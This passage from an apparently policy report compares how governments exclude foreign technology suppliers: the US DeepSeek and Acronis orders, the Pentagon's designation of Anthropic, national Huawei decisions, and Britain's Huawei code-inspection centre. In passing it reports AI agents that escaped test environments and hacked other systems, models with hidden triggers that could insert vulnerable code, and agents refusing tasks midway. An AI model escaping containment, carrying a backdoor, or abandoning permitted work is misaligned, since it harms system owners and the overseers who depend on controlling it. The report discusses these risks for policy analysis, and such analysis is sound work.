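| Trains DeepSeek's weights further and renames the model | Probably | Not unless something sends it there | Compare the weights, if the company allows it |
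| Trains a different model on text that DeepSeek's model wrote | Unclear | No | Examine training records, if the company kept them |
| Uses DeepSeek's model to help write ordinary software | Unclear, though the literal wording fits | Only while the programmers were working | Probably impossible after the fact |

A model trained on text from another model contains none of the other model's weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama, an American model, that it had trained on answers from its own reasoning model. An agency that used one of these would be running mostly American weights from a Chinese supplier. The order covers these versions because DeepSeek released them. If an American start-up trained Llama on DeepSeek's answers, whether the order applied would depend on how Homeland Security reads "implementation".

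The last row looks mostly absurd, because the security risk of a payroll program doesn't depend much on which chatbot helped to write it. A model with a hidden trigger could insert vulnerable code, but an order that reached this far would be almost unenforceable.

Federal contractors do much of the work of finding banned products. A standard contract clause requires them to check a government website for new orders at least every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supply or use a banned product. Mayer Brown writes that if they find one, they have three business days to report it and ten more to explain what they have done about it. Lawyers were already unsure how to apply the clause to ordinary software. The National Law Review warned that contractors were "left to speculate" about what counts as prohibited use.

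AI makes the inquiry harder because a contractor may not know where a model it licenses originally came from. Suppose a domestic firm sells the ministry a patching agent under a domestic brand but rents the underlying model from a cloud company. The ministry asks the firm, the firm asks the cloud company, and the cloud company forwards its own supplier's documentation, all without anyone examining the model. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these third-party products as a major tracking challenge.

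Homeland Security could make the order easier to follow by covering any product that contains DeepSeek's weights or weights trained from them, and by requiring suppliers to declare which models they started from. This would leave out models trained only on text generated by DeepSeek's models, but that might be acceptable because agencies could at least check whether contractors had complied.

### The order against Acronis

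The Act's first public order was against a company from a friendly country, the Swiss backup and security software maker Acronis. The Director of National Intelligence barred intelligence agencies from buying Acronis products and ordered them to remove any they had. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the order took effect on 11 July 2025 and has no end date. The public learned of it that September.

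The DeepSeek order gives more reasons than the Acronis order, which contained no findings. *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* quotes the Acronis order, which referred to information in the confidential notice to the company and directed officials with the right clearance to a classified network for more. Acronis may know why the Director excluded it, but its other customers, including European governments deciding whether to keep its software, have no findings to evaluate.

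The order applied only to intelligence agencies and systems, but the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for the federal government, then removed Acronis from its online store and told contractors that the order would apply to its main supply contracts. Inside Government Contracts notes that the rules don't explicitly stop other agencies from adopting an order too. A decision made for the most secret systems, on evidence nobody else can see, can therefore become nearly a government-wide ban.

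Backup software resembles the patching agent in that it reads nearly everything on a machine and can overwrite what is there during a restore. The Acronis order suggests that a supplier with that much access can lose its market even if its home state is not hostile. However, no reasons for the order were published, so some foreign link cannot be ruled out as the cause.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

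In 2026 the Pentagon used the same Act against an American company, Anthropic. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred customers from putting Claude in charge of lethal weapons or using it for mass spying on Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. It refused on 26 February.

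On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later his chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. Hegseth didn't need the council for this, because another part of the 2018 Act lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases. President Trump told all federal agencies in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, as the law firm Polsinelli reports in *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

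Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the second law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with the company. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

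On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the San Francisco ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, but the designation under the 2018 Act still has the appeals court's approval.

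The dispute is partly about what counts as a supply chain risk. The council's regulations define it as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, insert unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, in order to spy on or disrupt its users. The definition does not require a foreign connection. But most of its examples involve hostile acts, whereas Anthropic had openly stated contract terms that the Pentagon disliked.

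The majority has a point about the danger, because an agent that refuses a task halfway through can do as much damage as one that an enemy has switched off. The user needs to plan for such refusals whatever the supplier's motive. But nearly every AI supplier restricts how its models are used. If such restrictions can count as a supply chain risk, an official who wants better terms can threaten the supplier with exclusion. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon.

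This case also matters to foreign governments, because several of them buy from the same American suppliers. An American designation has usually counted as a warning about a product's security, but these governments will now need to check whether each designation reflects a security finding or a dispute over contract terms.

### Directing private buyers and banning all sales

A host state may also want to control what private companies use, since a power grid or telephone network can matter as much as a ministry. Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets the Secretary of State designate a supplier and then direct telephone and internet companies on how they use that supplier's equipment. The minister must judge that the direction is necessary for national security and that its demands are proportionate. In 2022 the government directed 35 operators to remove Huawei's equipment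 from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and to limit its share where they could still use it.

A British minister could not use this power against a ministry's patching agent, because a ministry is not a telecoms company. The Procurement Act 2023 fits better, because it allows a minister to put a supplier on a debarment list for national security reasons. The supplier can appeal to a court on the ground that the minister made a legal mistake.

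The European Commission proposed a broader version in January 2026. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Act would let the EU designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns and restrict high-risk suppliers from those countries in 18 critical sectors, including public administration. The Commission could also order measures short of a ban. The proposal would move much of the decision from national governments to the EU, although national security remains a national responsibility under the EU treaties.

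The US Commerce Department can ban all sales of a technology, a power it used against Kaspersky. Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) explains the test. Commerce must find that someone under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction designed, developed, made or supplied the technology. It must also find an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an otherwise unacceptable risk to national security.

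The procedure gives the parties a chance to avoid a ban. Commerce consults other agencies and issues an initial determination. The parties can reply or negotiate changes that would let the transaction go ahead. Commerce then makes a final determination to prohibit the transaction, allow it, or allow it with safeguards. It publishes any prohibition without confidential business information, and anyone who violates the prohibition may face civil or criminal penalties.

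Commerce's rule covers use and software updates as well as sales. As worded, it could reach DeepSeek's weights on a private American computer simply because a company under Chinese jurisdiction developed them. The Homeland Security order, by contrast, leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times. A ban on all use would be extremely hard to enforce because many copies of the weights are already on people's machines.

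China has a review procedure that can bar a foreign supplier from its critical infrastructure. The Cyberspace Administration of China opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023. On 21 May it announced, without publishing technical details, that Micron's products had serious security problems, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Under the 2022 review rules, officials may consider both whether somebody could misuse a product and whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt its supply. A supplier can complain that reviewers were biased, but the rules provide no independent appeal.

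More recent Chinese limits have been less formal. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, out of concern that it could send confidential information abroad. American officials had much the same concern about Kaspersky. The Chinese authorities published no order, so the suppliers had nothing to challenge.

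Chan reports that in October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. A host state that admits a Chinese model could therefore find that it can't get the next version.

### Regulating the product in the EU

Unlike all these powers, the EU's AI Act applies regardless of the supplier's nationality, so France's Mistral has to follow the same law as its American and Chinese competitors. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

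The Commission may soon use these powers on agents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models.

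A ministry considering privileged access can learn more from these incidents than from where a company is based. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is doing roughly what the ministry fears an agent would do on the ministry's network. Through an investigation, the Commission could also get records that no single ministry could demand, such as logs of what the agents did and notes on why the containment failed.

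The Commission has to connect the incidents to a breach of the Act, which may be difficult. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. That argument has some force if the models were unreleased and the tests were internal. It is weaker if an agent entered someone else's computers, because the harm then happened outside the laboratory. The companies could respond before the Commission fined them, and could challenge any fine in the EU's courts.

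Even a successful investigation would show the ministry only whether the provider had broken the Act. A provider can follow every rule and still receive a secret order from its home state. The Act doesn't treat that possibility as a breach, so a host state that worries about it also needs a procurement rule or an exclusion power.

### Attaching conditions

A state can admit an agent on conditions instead of banning it or admitting it without restrictions. Most of these powers allow this to some extent. The American council has to consider less intrusive measures before it recommends an order. The Commerce Department can negotiate safeguards, and a British direction can limit where a product is used without requiring its removal everywhere.

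An agency under an American order can ask for an exception for the whole agency, for particular activities, or just for the time it needs to comply. Under the DeepSeek order, the request goes to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The requesting agency must give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function, and describe any other measures that would reduce the risk.

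Suppose a civilian agency runs a patching agent on DeepSeek's open weights. The agency could propose to block all outgoing connections, have the agent draft each command for a human administrator to run, and freeze the model at one version. These measures would address the concerns about Chinese servers and intelligence law. They wouldn't rule out a hidden trigger in the model, but the administrator would see each command before running it.

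The agency might still be refused, because good safeguards alone aren't a compelling justification. It would also have to show that it needs this model, which is difficult when American suppliers sell comparable ones. That rule may make sense for the United States, which loses little by excluding DeepSeek. A country with no strong domestic model would lose much more, and would have better reason to approve use based on safeguards alone.

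Someone also has to check that conditions are being met. A ministry can confirm for itself that it has blocked outgoing connections. But if it depends on the supplier's promise that a hosted model will stay the same, or that no engineer abroad can reach it, the ministry needs the right to inspect the system and the skill to do so. A government without either is relying on the supplier's word. If it distrusts the supplier, an exclusion order may be more honest than conditions it can't check.

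## Why governments judged the same supplier differently

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, sold much the same 5G equipment everywhere, but governments reached opposite decisions about it. Australia banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. Hungary allowed it, stressing that nobody had produced evidence of misuse. *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited* (Rühlig, 2025), a study for the French research institute Ifri, reports that independent reviewers had found poor security engineering in Huawei's products but no proof of deliberate backdoors. Unless some governments held secret evidence, those that banned Huawei and those that allowed it had similar technical findings.

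A 5G network has a core, which routes traffic and manages connections, and a radio access network, whose base stations and antennas connect phones. Several governments kept Huawei out of the core but tolerated it in the radio access network. Rühlig notes that the two parts have become harder to separate, because 5G software moves sensitive functions from the core towards the edge of the network.

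### What two cross-national studies found

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) used press reports to classify 70 of the world's larger economies by their stance on Huawei as of 15 October 2021. It counted 18 states that used Huawei freely, 23 that were open to it, 23 that restricted it considerably or whose operators avoided it, and 6 that banned it outright (Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden).

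They then tested three explanations. States might be reacting to China's power, following the United States because they depend on it for protection, or leaning towards whichever power they trade with most. Dependence on American protection fitted the evidence best. The researchers calculated how a state's likely stance changes as each tie to the United States goes from its lowest to highest value, with the other ties held at their averages.

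| Tie to the United States | Chance of unrestricted use | Chance of a full ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alliance, compared with an alliance | 41% falls to 20% | 2% rises to 6% |
| Fewest US troops, compared with most | 44% falls to 5% | 2% rises to 25% |
| No US arms imports, compared with the highest share | 31% falls to 8% | 4% rises to 18% |

These effects are large, but those for troops and arms are differences between extremes, and most states fall in between. Even a state with the most American troops had only a one in four chance of a full ban.

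The evidence on rivalry with China was mixed. States with bigger economies and military budgets were more likely to reject Huawei, but distance from Beijing made no difference. Of six trade measures, only imports from China had an effect, making states somewhat more accepting. The article gives different levels of statistical significance for this effect in its text and its results table. The trade figures covered only 52 of the 70 states.

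Li (2024), in *Technology War Frontier*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, classified 185 countries by whether they had restricted Huawei, and about a fifth had. Arms transfers were again associated with the decision. By Li's coefficients, a country that received as many American weapons as the largest recipient was about 25 percentage points more likely to restrict Huawei than one that received none. For Chinese weapons, the same difference was associated with a likelihood about 27 points lower.

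Li found that countries that traded more with China were more likely to restrict Huawei, which appears to contradict Christie and colleagues. Li attributes this to protectionism. But the thesis uses a formula to predict trade from the size of each economy, its distance from China and its continent, instead of using actual trade figures. The result may therefore mostly repeat Christie and colleagues' finding that bigger economies were more likely to say no. Trade deficits, which Li took from real data, had a small effect that was not statistically significant in one version of the model.

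### What the correlations leave open

Japan hosts American troops partly because it fears China, and that fear could explain its Huawei ban even without American pressure. The regressions cannot separate the effect of American pressure from the effect of fearing China.

The studies' measures of restriction also partly reflect American influence. Li counts a country as restrictive if it joined the Clean Network, a 2020 US State Department campaign to keep Chinese suppliers out of telecoms networks. Christie and colleagues count a 5G security agreement with the United States as one sign of considerable restrictions. Countries close to Washington were always more likely to sign up to either, whatever they did about Chinese equipment in their networks.

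South Korea, Kuwait and Qatar are big exceptions. All three host large American forces, yet Christie and colleagues classify South Korea as open to Huawei and the other two as using it freely. *Decoupling from China*, a comparison of three American allies in Asia, contrasts South Korea's muted response with that of Australia, which banned Huawei before the United States did.

Governments also watched one another, so 70 states are fewer than 70 independent decisions. A northern European telecoms official told Rühlig in 2019 that the rest of the continent would follow whatever Germany did. (It didn't, because Germany took too long.)

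Neither study tested how much Huawei equipment a country already had, or what replacing it would cost. Individual cases provide better evidence on those.

### How Britain changed its mind in six months

In January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei into its 5G networks on conditions. Operators had to keep it out of the core and other sensitive parts, and limit it to 35 per cent of the access network by 2023. The government's security experts were satisfied that they could manage the remaining risk, but warned that further American sanctions might change their assessment. Britain had unusual grounds for confidence because a dedicated centre had examined Huawei's code for years, though it often criticised what it found.

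Fortune's *Europe opts against an outright Huawei ban* (2020) reported that the EU also declined to ban Huawei outright a day after Britain's decision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the British approach gave political cover to undecided governments, which reasoned that if America's closest intelligence partner could manage the risk, they might be able to as well.

On 15 May the US Commerce Department changed its export rules so that chip factories anywhere in the world needed an American licence to make Huawei-designed chips with American technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories used it, so Huawei would have to find other parts or redesign its products.

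Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the consequences and concluded that Huawei would have to substantially reconfigure its supply chain, and that the agency did not have enough confidence in any of the alternatives. Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G* reported that the agency also expected the new products to be harder to analyse and its years of experience with the old ones to be less useful.

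On 14 July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government's announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, gave the American sanctions as the reason. British experts no longer expected to be able to vouch for Huawei's future equipment. No discovery of sabotage prompted the reversal, and Britain's official view of Huawei's loyalty had not changed since January.

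That explains the ban on purchases better than the removal. Equipment already on the masts contained the old chips, which the experts had accepted. The sanctions did affect this equipment, because it would need spare parts and updates, but the seven-year deadline for removing it suggests that the government did not see an urgent danger. The government was also less strict about fibre broadband, advising operators to stop buying new Huawei equipment within two years. It had managed Huawei's presence there since 2005 and did not want operators to depend on a single remaining supplier.

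Politics probably accounts for part of the difference. In March, 38 Conservative MPs rebelled against their own government over Huawei, and China imposed its national security law on Hong Kong two weeks before the July decision. CFR lists the sanctions as one of two factors behind the reversal.

Later events partly support the technical argument. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, reports Huawei's claim that it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards by 2023. British reviewers would have had to assess a substantially different product, though not necessarily a more dangerous one.

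In January, Britain resisted American lobbying to ban Huawei. It banned the company after Washington changed the product itself, which the United States could do even to a country that was not its ally. A regression would still count Britain as an American ally that banned Huawei, as the theory predicts.

### Why Germany, Spain and many African states kept the equipment

Germany hosted American troops, was allied with Washington and had warnings from its own intelligence agencies, but it also had a great deal of Huawei equipment. A 2021 law required three ministries and the Chancellery to agree before the government could exclude a supplier, and they never agreed.

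In July 2024 the government signed contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica instead. The operators agreed to remove critical components made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from their core networks by 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages their radio networks by 2029. Rühlig argues that this changed very little, because the cores were already almost free of Chinese parts and the radio equipment itself could stay. He expected China's share of the German radio network to remain at about 60 per cent until at least 2028.

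Christie and colleagues class Germany, like France and Finland, as having considerable restrictions. Their scale measures official policy and operators' contracts, which can be a poor guide to the equipment installed on the masts.

Money and trade explain much of the German outcome. The operators threatened to demand compensation, and the Chancellery worried about being sued. China's ambassador had warned of consequences in 2019, and German carmakers depended heavily on Chinese sales. Deutsche Telekom said that excluding Huawei would mean "Armageddon", although its American subsidiary had built a 5G network without Huawei equipment. Rühlig points out that other EU states cut the Chinese share sharply within two years. This was cheaper for them because they were already replacing equipment for 5G.

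Germany may now go further. A maintenance error caused a radio failure that stopped trains across the country in June 2026, but experts called for the quick removal of Chinese technology, according to WinFuture's *Nach Bahn-Chaos* (2026). In November, Semlali's *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois* (2026) cited a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that the German network regulator was considering classifying 5G base stations as especially sensitive. That could lead to a ban on Chinese base stations, which the 2024 contracts had left in place.

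El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) reported in October that Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks. Spain and Germany are the EU countries most exposed to Chinese technology suppliers. A Spanish regulator had told Rühlig that Spain traded less with China than some countries did but needed it for its development. Sweden, home to Huawei's rival Ericsson, explicitly banned Huawei in 2020, and Huawei lost two appeals against the ban, according to TeleGeography's *Chinese Checkers*.

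In much of Africa, the alternative to Huawei was often a slower network or none. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) estimates that Huawei built 70 per cent of the continent's 4G networks. Chinese suppliers offered competitive equipment, faster construction and loans that Western companies would not match. The paper calls this a rational choice at the time but identifies a new drawback, which is that some of the strongest AI tools for finding security flaws now go only to selected organisations, and these do not include the Chinese firms whose equipment runs the networks.

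### What removal costs

The United States paid its smaller telecoms companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission, which runs the programme, then found that the companies' reasonable costs were $4.98 billion. For more than two years it could reimburse only about 40 cents of each dollar, and many companies asked for more time. In December 2024 Congress let the commission borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. Most of this money was for rural networks, since the largest American operators had never relied on Huawei.

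The British government estimated that its decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years (Johnston, 2020, *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*). Operators have about a year left before the 2027 deadline. BT, one of the largest, missed an interim deadline to remove Huawei from its network core by the end of 2023.

Operators expect removal across the EU to cost about €40 billion, roughly four times the European Commission's figure, according to Udinmwen's *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more* (2026). They have a reason to estimate high, because they would have to pay much of the bill, and Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reported in September that they were still opposed. The Commission is proposing the restrictions, so it has a reason to estimate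 low.

The cost of excluding Huawei depends largely on timing. An operator that was already about to replace its equipment pays only the difference in price between Huawei and a rival, while one that has just installed Huawei equipment pays for the same network twice.

### Whether the same factors fit DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a test of how governments respond when a supplier costs almost nothing to remove, since none had built a national network around its chatbot. The table compares some governments' responses to DeepSeek with Christie and colleagues' classification of their stance on Huawei.

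| State | Stance on Huawei in 2021 | Response to DeepSeek in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Full ban | Ordered its removal from federal systems and devices |
| Taiwan | Outside the sample, but already barred Chinese telecoms equipment | Banned it in government bodies |
| Italy | Considerable restrictions | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |
| South Korea | Open | Ministries blocked it, and the privacy regulator had new downloads suspended for just over two months |
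| India | Considerable restrictions | The finance ministry told staff to avoid it on office devices, but the technology minister planned to host its model on Indian servers |
| Malaysia | Considerable restrictions | A deputy minister announced a national AI project using DeepSeek and Huawei chips, and soon withdrew the remarks |

An explanation based on security ties to the United States seems to fit Australia and Taiwan. But both also have their own reasons to fear China, so it is again hard to separate the two causes.

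South Korea was open to Huawei but acted against DeepSeek within weeks. Its alliance with the United States had not changed, but blocking a website is far cheaper than replacing thousands of base stations. Fear of losing exports to China may also have discouraged South Korea from banning Huawei, while a temporary limit on one app gave Beijing less reason to retaliate.

Italy's action against DeepSeek had little to do with alliances, since the same regulator had blocked ChatGPT, an American product, for about a month in 2023. DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator disagreed. South Korea's privacy regulator allowed downloads to resume after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data, whereas rewriting a privacy policy would not have satisfied Huawei's critics.

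India's finance ministry named ChatGPT in the same instruction as DeepSeek because it was concerned about confidential files going to outside servers. The technology minister's plan addressed this by running DeepSeek's model in India. Both positions make sense if server location matters more than the developer's nationality.

These few prominent cases over-represent governments that acted, since a ministry that allows DeepSeek seldom announces it. Most of the restrictions concerned chatbots on officials' devices, and the same governments might decide differently about an agent that patches servers, which is both more dangerous and more useful.

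Public opinion may affect the decision too. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in 25 countries about whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Pew did not ask whether people would accept an American or Chinese agent in their tax office, but the results give no sign that the public in most of these countries regards the United States as the obviously safe choice.

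### What this predicts for agents

If the Huawei pattern holds, states that depend on American protection will be the most likely to keep Chinese agents away from privileged access, regardless of test results. Poorer states with few other offers will be more likely to accept these agents, especially if the supplier also provides computers and loans. States that install an agent early and build many services around it will find reasons to keep it, as Germany did with its Huawei base stations.

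The British case suggests that a government could also withdraw approval without anyone finding a flaw. Suppose the ministry with four hundred servers approves a hosted Chinese model, and new American export controls then force the supplier to move it to different chips and software. The ministry's experts might decide that their earlier tests are no longer sufficient evidence. If the ministry had downloaded the weights instead, it would not face this problem until it wanted a newer version.

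These predictions could prove wrong if switching suppliers is easy. A fairly small change lets the ministry's scaffolding use a different model, whereas replacing a country's base stations takes years. If agents remain that easy to replace, governments can reverse an early choice, and they can ban a supplier or try one out without risking billions. Switching may become harder over time, though, as staff lose the skills to do the work themselves and each new model needs its own tests and permissions.

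The alternatives are also different. A country that rejected Huawei could please Washington by buying from Ericsson in Sweden or Nokia in Finland. A country that rejects a Chinese agent will often have to buy an American one, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that relying on American suppliers has risks too. The Huawei studies cannot be used to predict how allies will behave when the supplier they worry about is the United States, which protects them.

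Open weights may weaken the influence of alliances further. In Christie and colleagues' data, Singapore, a close American security partner, is among the states that restricted or avoided Huawei. Yet in November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on weights from Alibaba, a Chinese company, after building earlier versions on American ones. That model handles regional languages and has no privileged access. If several governments under American protection let agents built on Chinese weights administer their systems, the pattern seen with Huawei would not hold for agents.

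## Inspecting source code in evaluation and transparency centres

Britain had been examining Huawei's source code, the instructions that programmers write, for nearly ten years when it ordered the company out of its 5G networks in 2020. It did this at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. This is probably the closest inspection of a foreign supplier that any government has publicly described, so the centre's record is the best available evidence of what reading code can establish.

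### How the Huawei centre worked

Huawei owned and funded the centre, so the British government based its safeguards on who worked there and what they examined. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which usually took about six months. In 2018 one recruit failed the vetting after starting work and had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019).

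The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which Huawei products mattered to national security. Each year it agreed a programme of work with the evaluation centre and the telephone companies, and an NCSC technical director approved the final version. The goal was to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

For each evaluation, the centre requested source code and hardware, which Huawei had to deliver by an agreed deadline. The code was too long to read in full, so analysts scanned all of it with software tools and kept developing new ones. They also tested the equipment on replicas of the operators' networks. A product evaluation covered a single product, while a solution evaluation covered a group of products as a particular operator had deployed them.

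When the analysts found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But if the flaw was nationally significant, they could withhold the details from Huawei until Britain had protected its networks, as happened in 2019. The centre could later check whether Huawei's repair worked.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff at the end of the year | 38 | 39 | 39 |
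| Product evaluations | 39 | 42 | 24 |
| Solution evaluations | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) gives the figures for 2019, and its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) gives those for 2020. Output fell in 2020 to 30 reports, including one on software quality, because the pandemic kept many analysts out of the secure offices where they had to do their main work.

The oversight board supervised all this. The head of the NCSC chaired it and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, but GCHQ could overrule the other members. The government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence every year. The auditors, who also had security clearance, checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre's money, hiring, purchasing, choice of work or reports. The NCSC, not the auditors, reviewed the technical work.

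The auditors found no major problems, but some of the minor ones bear on the centre's independence. In 2019 three reports, all on low-impact flaws, reached Huawei before the centre had formally given them to the NCSC or the operators. Huawei delivered hardware late in 5 of 30 cases that year and in 6 of 9 the next. The centre was independent in practice, but only because Huawei delegated powers to it, including control of its budget and hiring, which went to its managing director. The letter delegating that control expired in December 2020, and Huawei was late in renewing it.

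In 2020 a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board did not give details, but it insisted that no contract or negotiation should constrain that choice.

A third country's decision can reduce a host state's ability to inspect a product. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist. The centre was part of that company, so it had difficulty obtaining some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, which Huawei still owned indirectly.

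### Checking that the inspectors had the right code

Telephone companies install software as a binary, a file of machine instructions that people find very hard to read. A program called a compiler produces the binary from source code. A dishonest supplier could show inspectors harmless source code and ship a binary built from different code.

Inspectors look for binary equivalence, which is proof that the program installed in a network was built from the source code they read. They compile the source code themselves with the supplier's build tools and compare the result with the supplier's binary. The two files may differ, for example because the compiler writes the date into each one, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference.

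The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought, which was not enough to rebuild the product. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all the code and the means of building it.

The promise did not solve the problem, because Huawei's build process was disorganised. The virtual machines on which it compiled software still contained source code and leftover files from earlier builds. Some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source. Huawei managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on versions of other software that the operators' networks couldn't provide.

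By the end of 2019 the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight builds. The board again reported eight for 2020, without saying whether they were the same builds. For most of its first decade, the centre therefore could not prove that the code it was examining was the code running in British networks. It could still find ordinary mistakes, which were probably in both versions, but it would have had much more trouble catching a supplier that was deliberately deceiving it.

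A match proves where a binary came from, but, as the HCSEC Oversight Board warned, it "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". If inspectors miss a backdoor in the source code, the binary will contain the backdoor and still match.

Huawei also supplied different versions of the same product to different customers. In 2019 the centre had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so it couldn't rely on what inspectors in other countries had found.

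### What "limited assurance" meant

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, and in 2019 significantly more. Many were basic, such as factory-set passwords and flaws that would let an outsider crash the equipment. The code in some broadband equipment was so poor that the NCSC told Huawei to rewrite part of it. Huawei patched the immediate flaws on time, but in doing so added a command that switched off some of the product's defences.

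The board concluded that it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks from Huawei's equipment. This judgment concerned Huawei's engineering and Britain's ability to cope with it, not Huawei's loyalty. Because of the centre's work, operators knew the defects in their existing equipment fairly well and could work around them. In an emergency, the NCSC could also direct Huawei to make repairs. None of this applied to products the centre had not yet examined, which would probably have similar defects.

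The inspections were much better at getting individual flaws fixed than at changing how Huawei wrote software. In 2020 Huawei repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported. The company had announced in 2018 that it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but two years later the HCSEC Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products.

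The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and it knew of no case in which anyone had exploited them in Britain. This is evidence in Huawei's favour, since vetted specialists had spent years looking at the code. But a spy who wanted a way into a network would try to make it look like a careless mistake, and it could be hard to tell apart from the hundreds of real ones in Huawei's code.

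It is hard to tell bad coding habits from sabotage, as an example from Huawei shows. The company's coding rules discouraged certain functions because programmers often misuse them in ways that attackers can exploit. The inspectors found that some developers had redefined the safe functions so that they ran the unsafe ones. The NCSC suspected that the developers were hiding bad habits from Huawei's own checks, which is probably right, but a saboteur could have done the same thing.

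The government ordered Huawei's removal after American sanctions forced changes to the equipment, not as a direct result of the centre's findings. The inspectors had begun to analyse modified products in late 2019, and the extra hardware work might limit how many products they could examine, and therefore how many Britain could use.

### Kaspersky's and Microsoft's transparency centres

Most suppliers that open their code offer something much weaker, usually a transparency centre, which is a secure site where governments or customers can examine the code. Kaspersky opened its first in Zurich in November 2018 and now lists centres in 13 cities and also offers remote access. Visitors may look at source code, software updates, threat detection rules and the results of outside audits.

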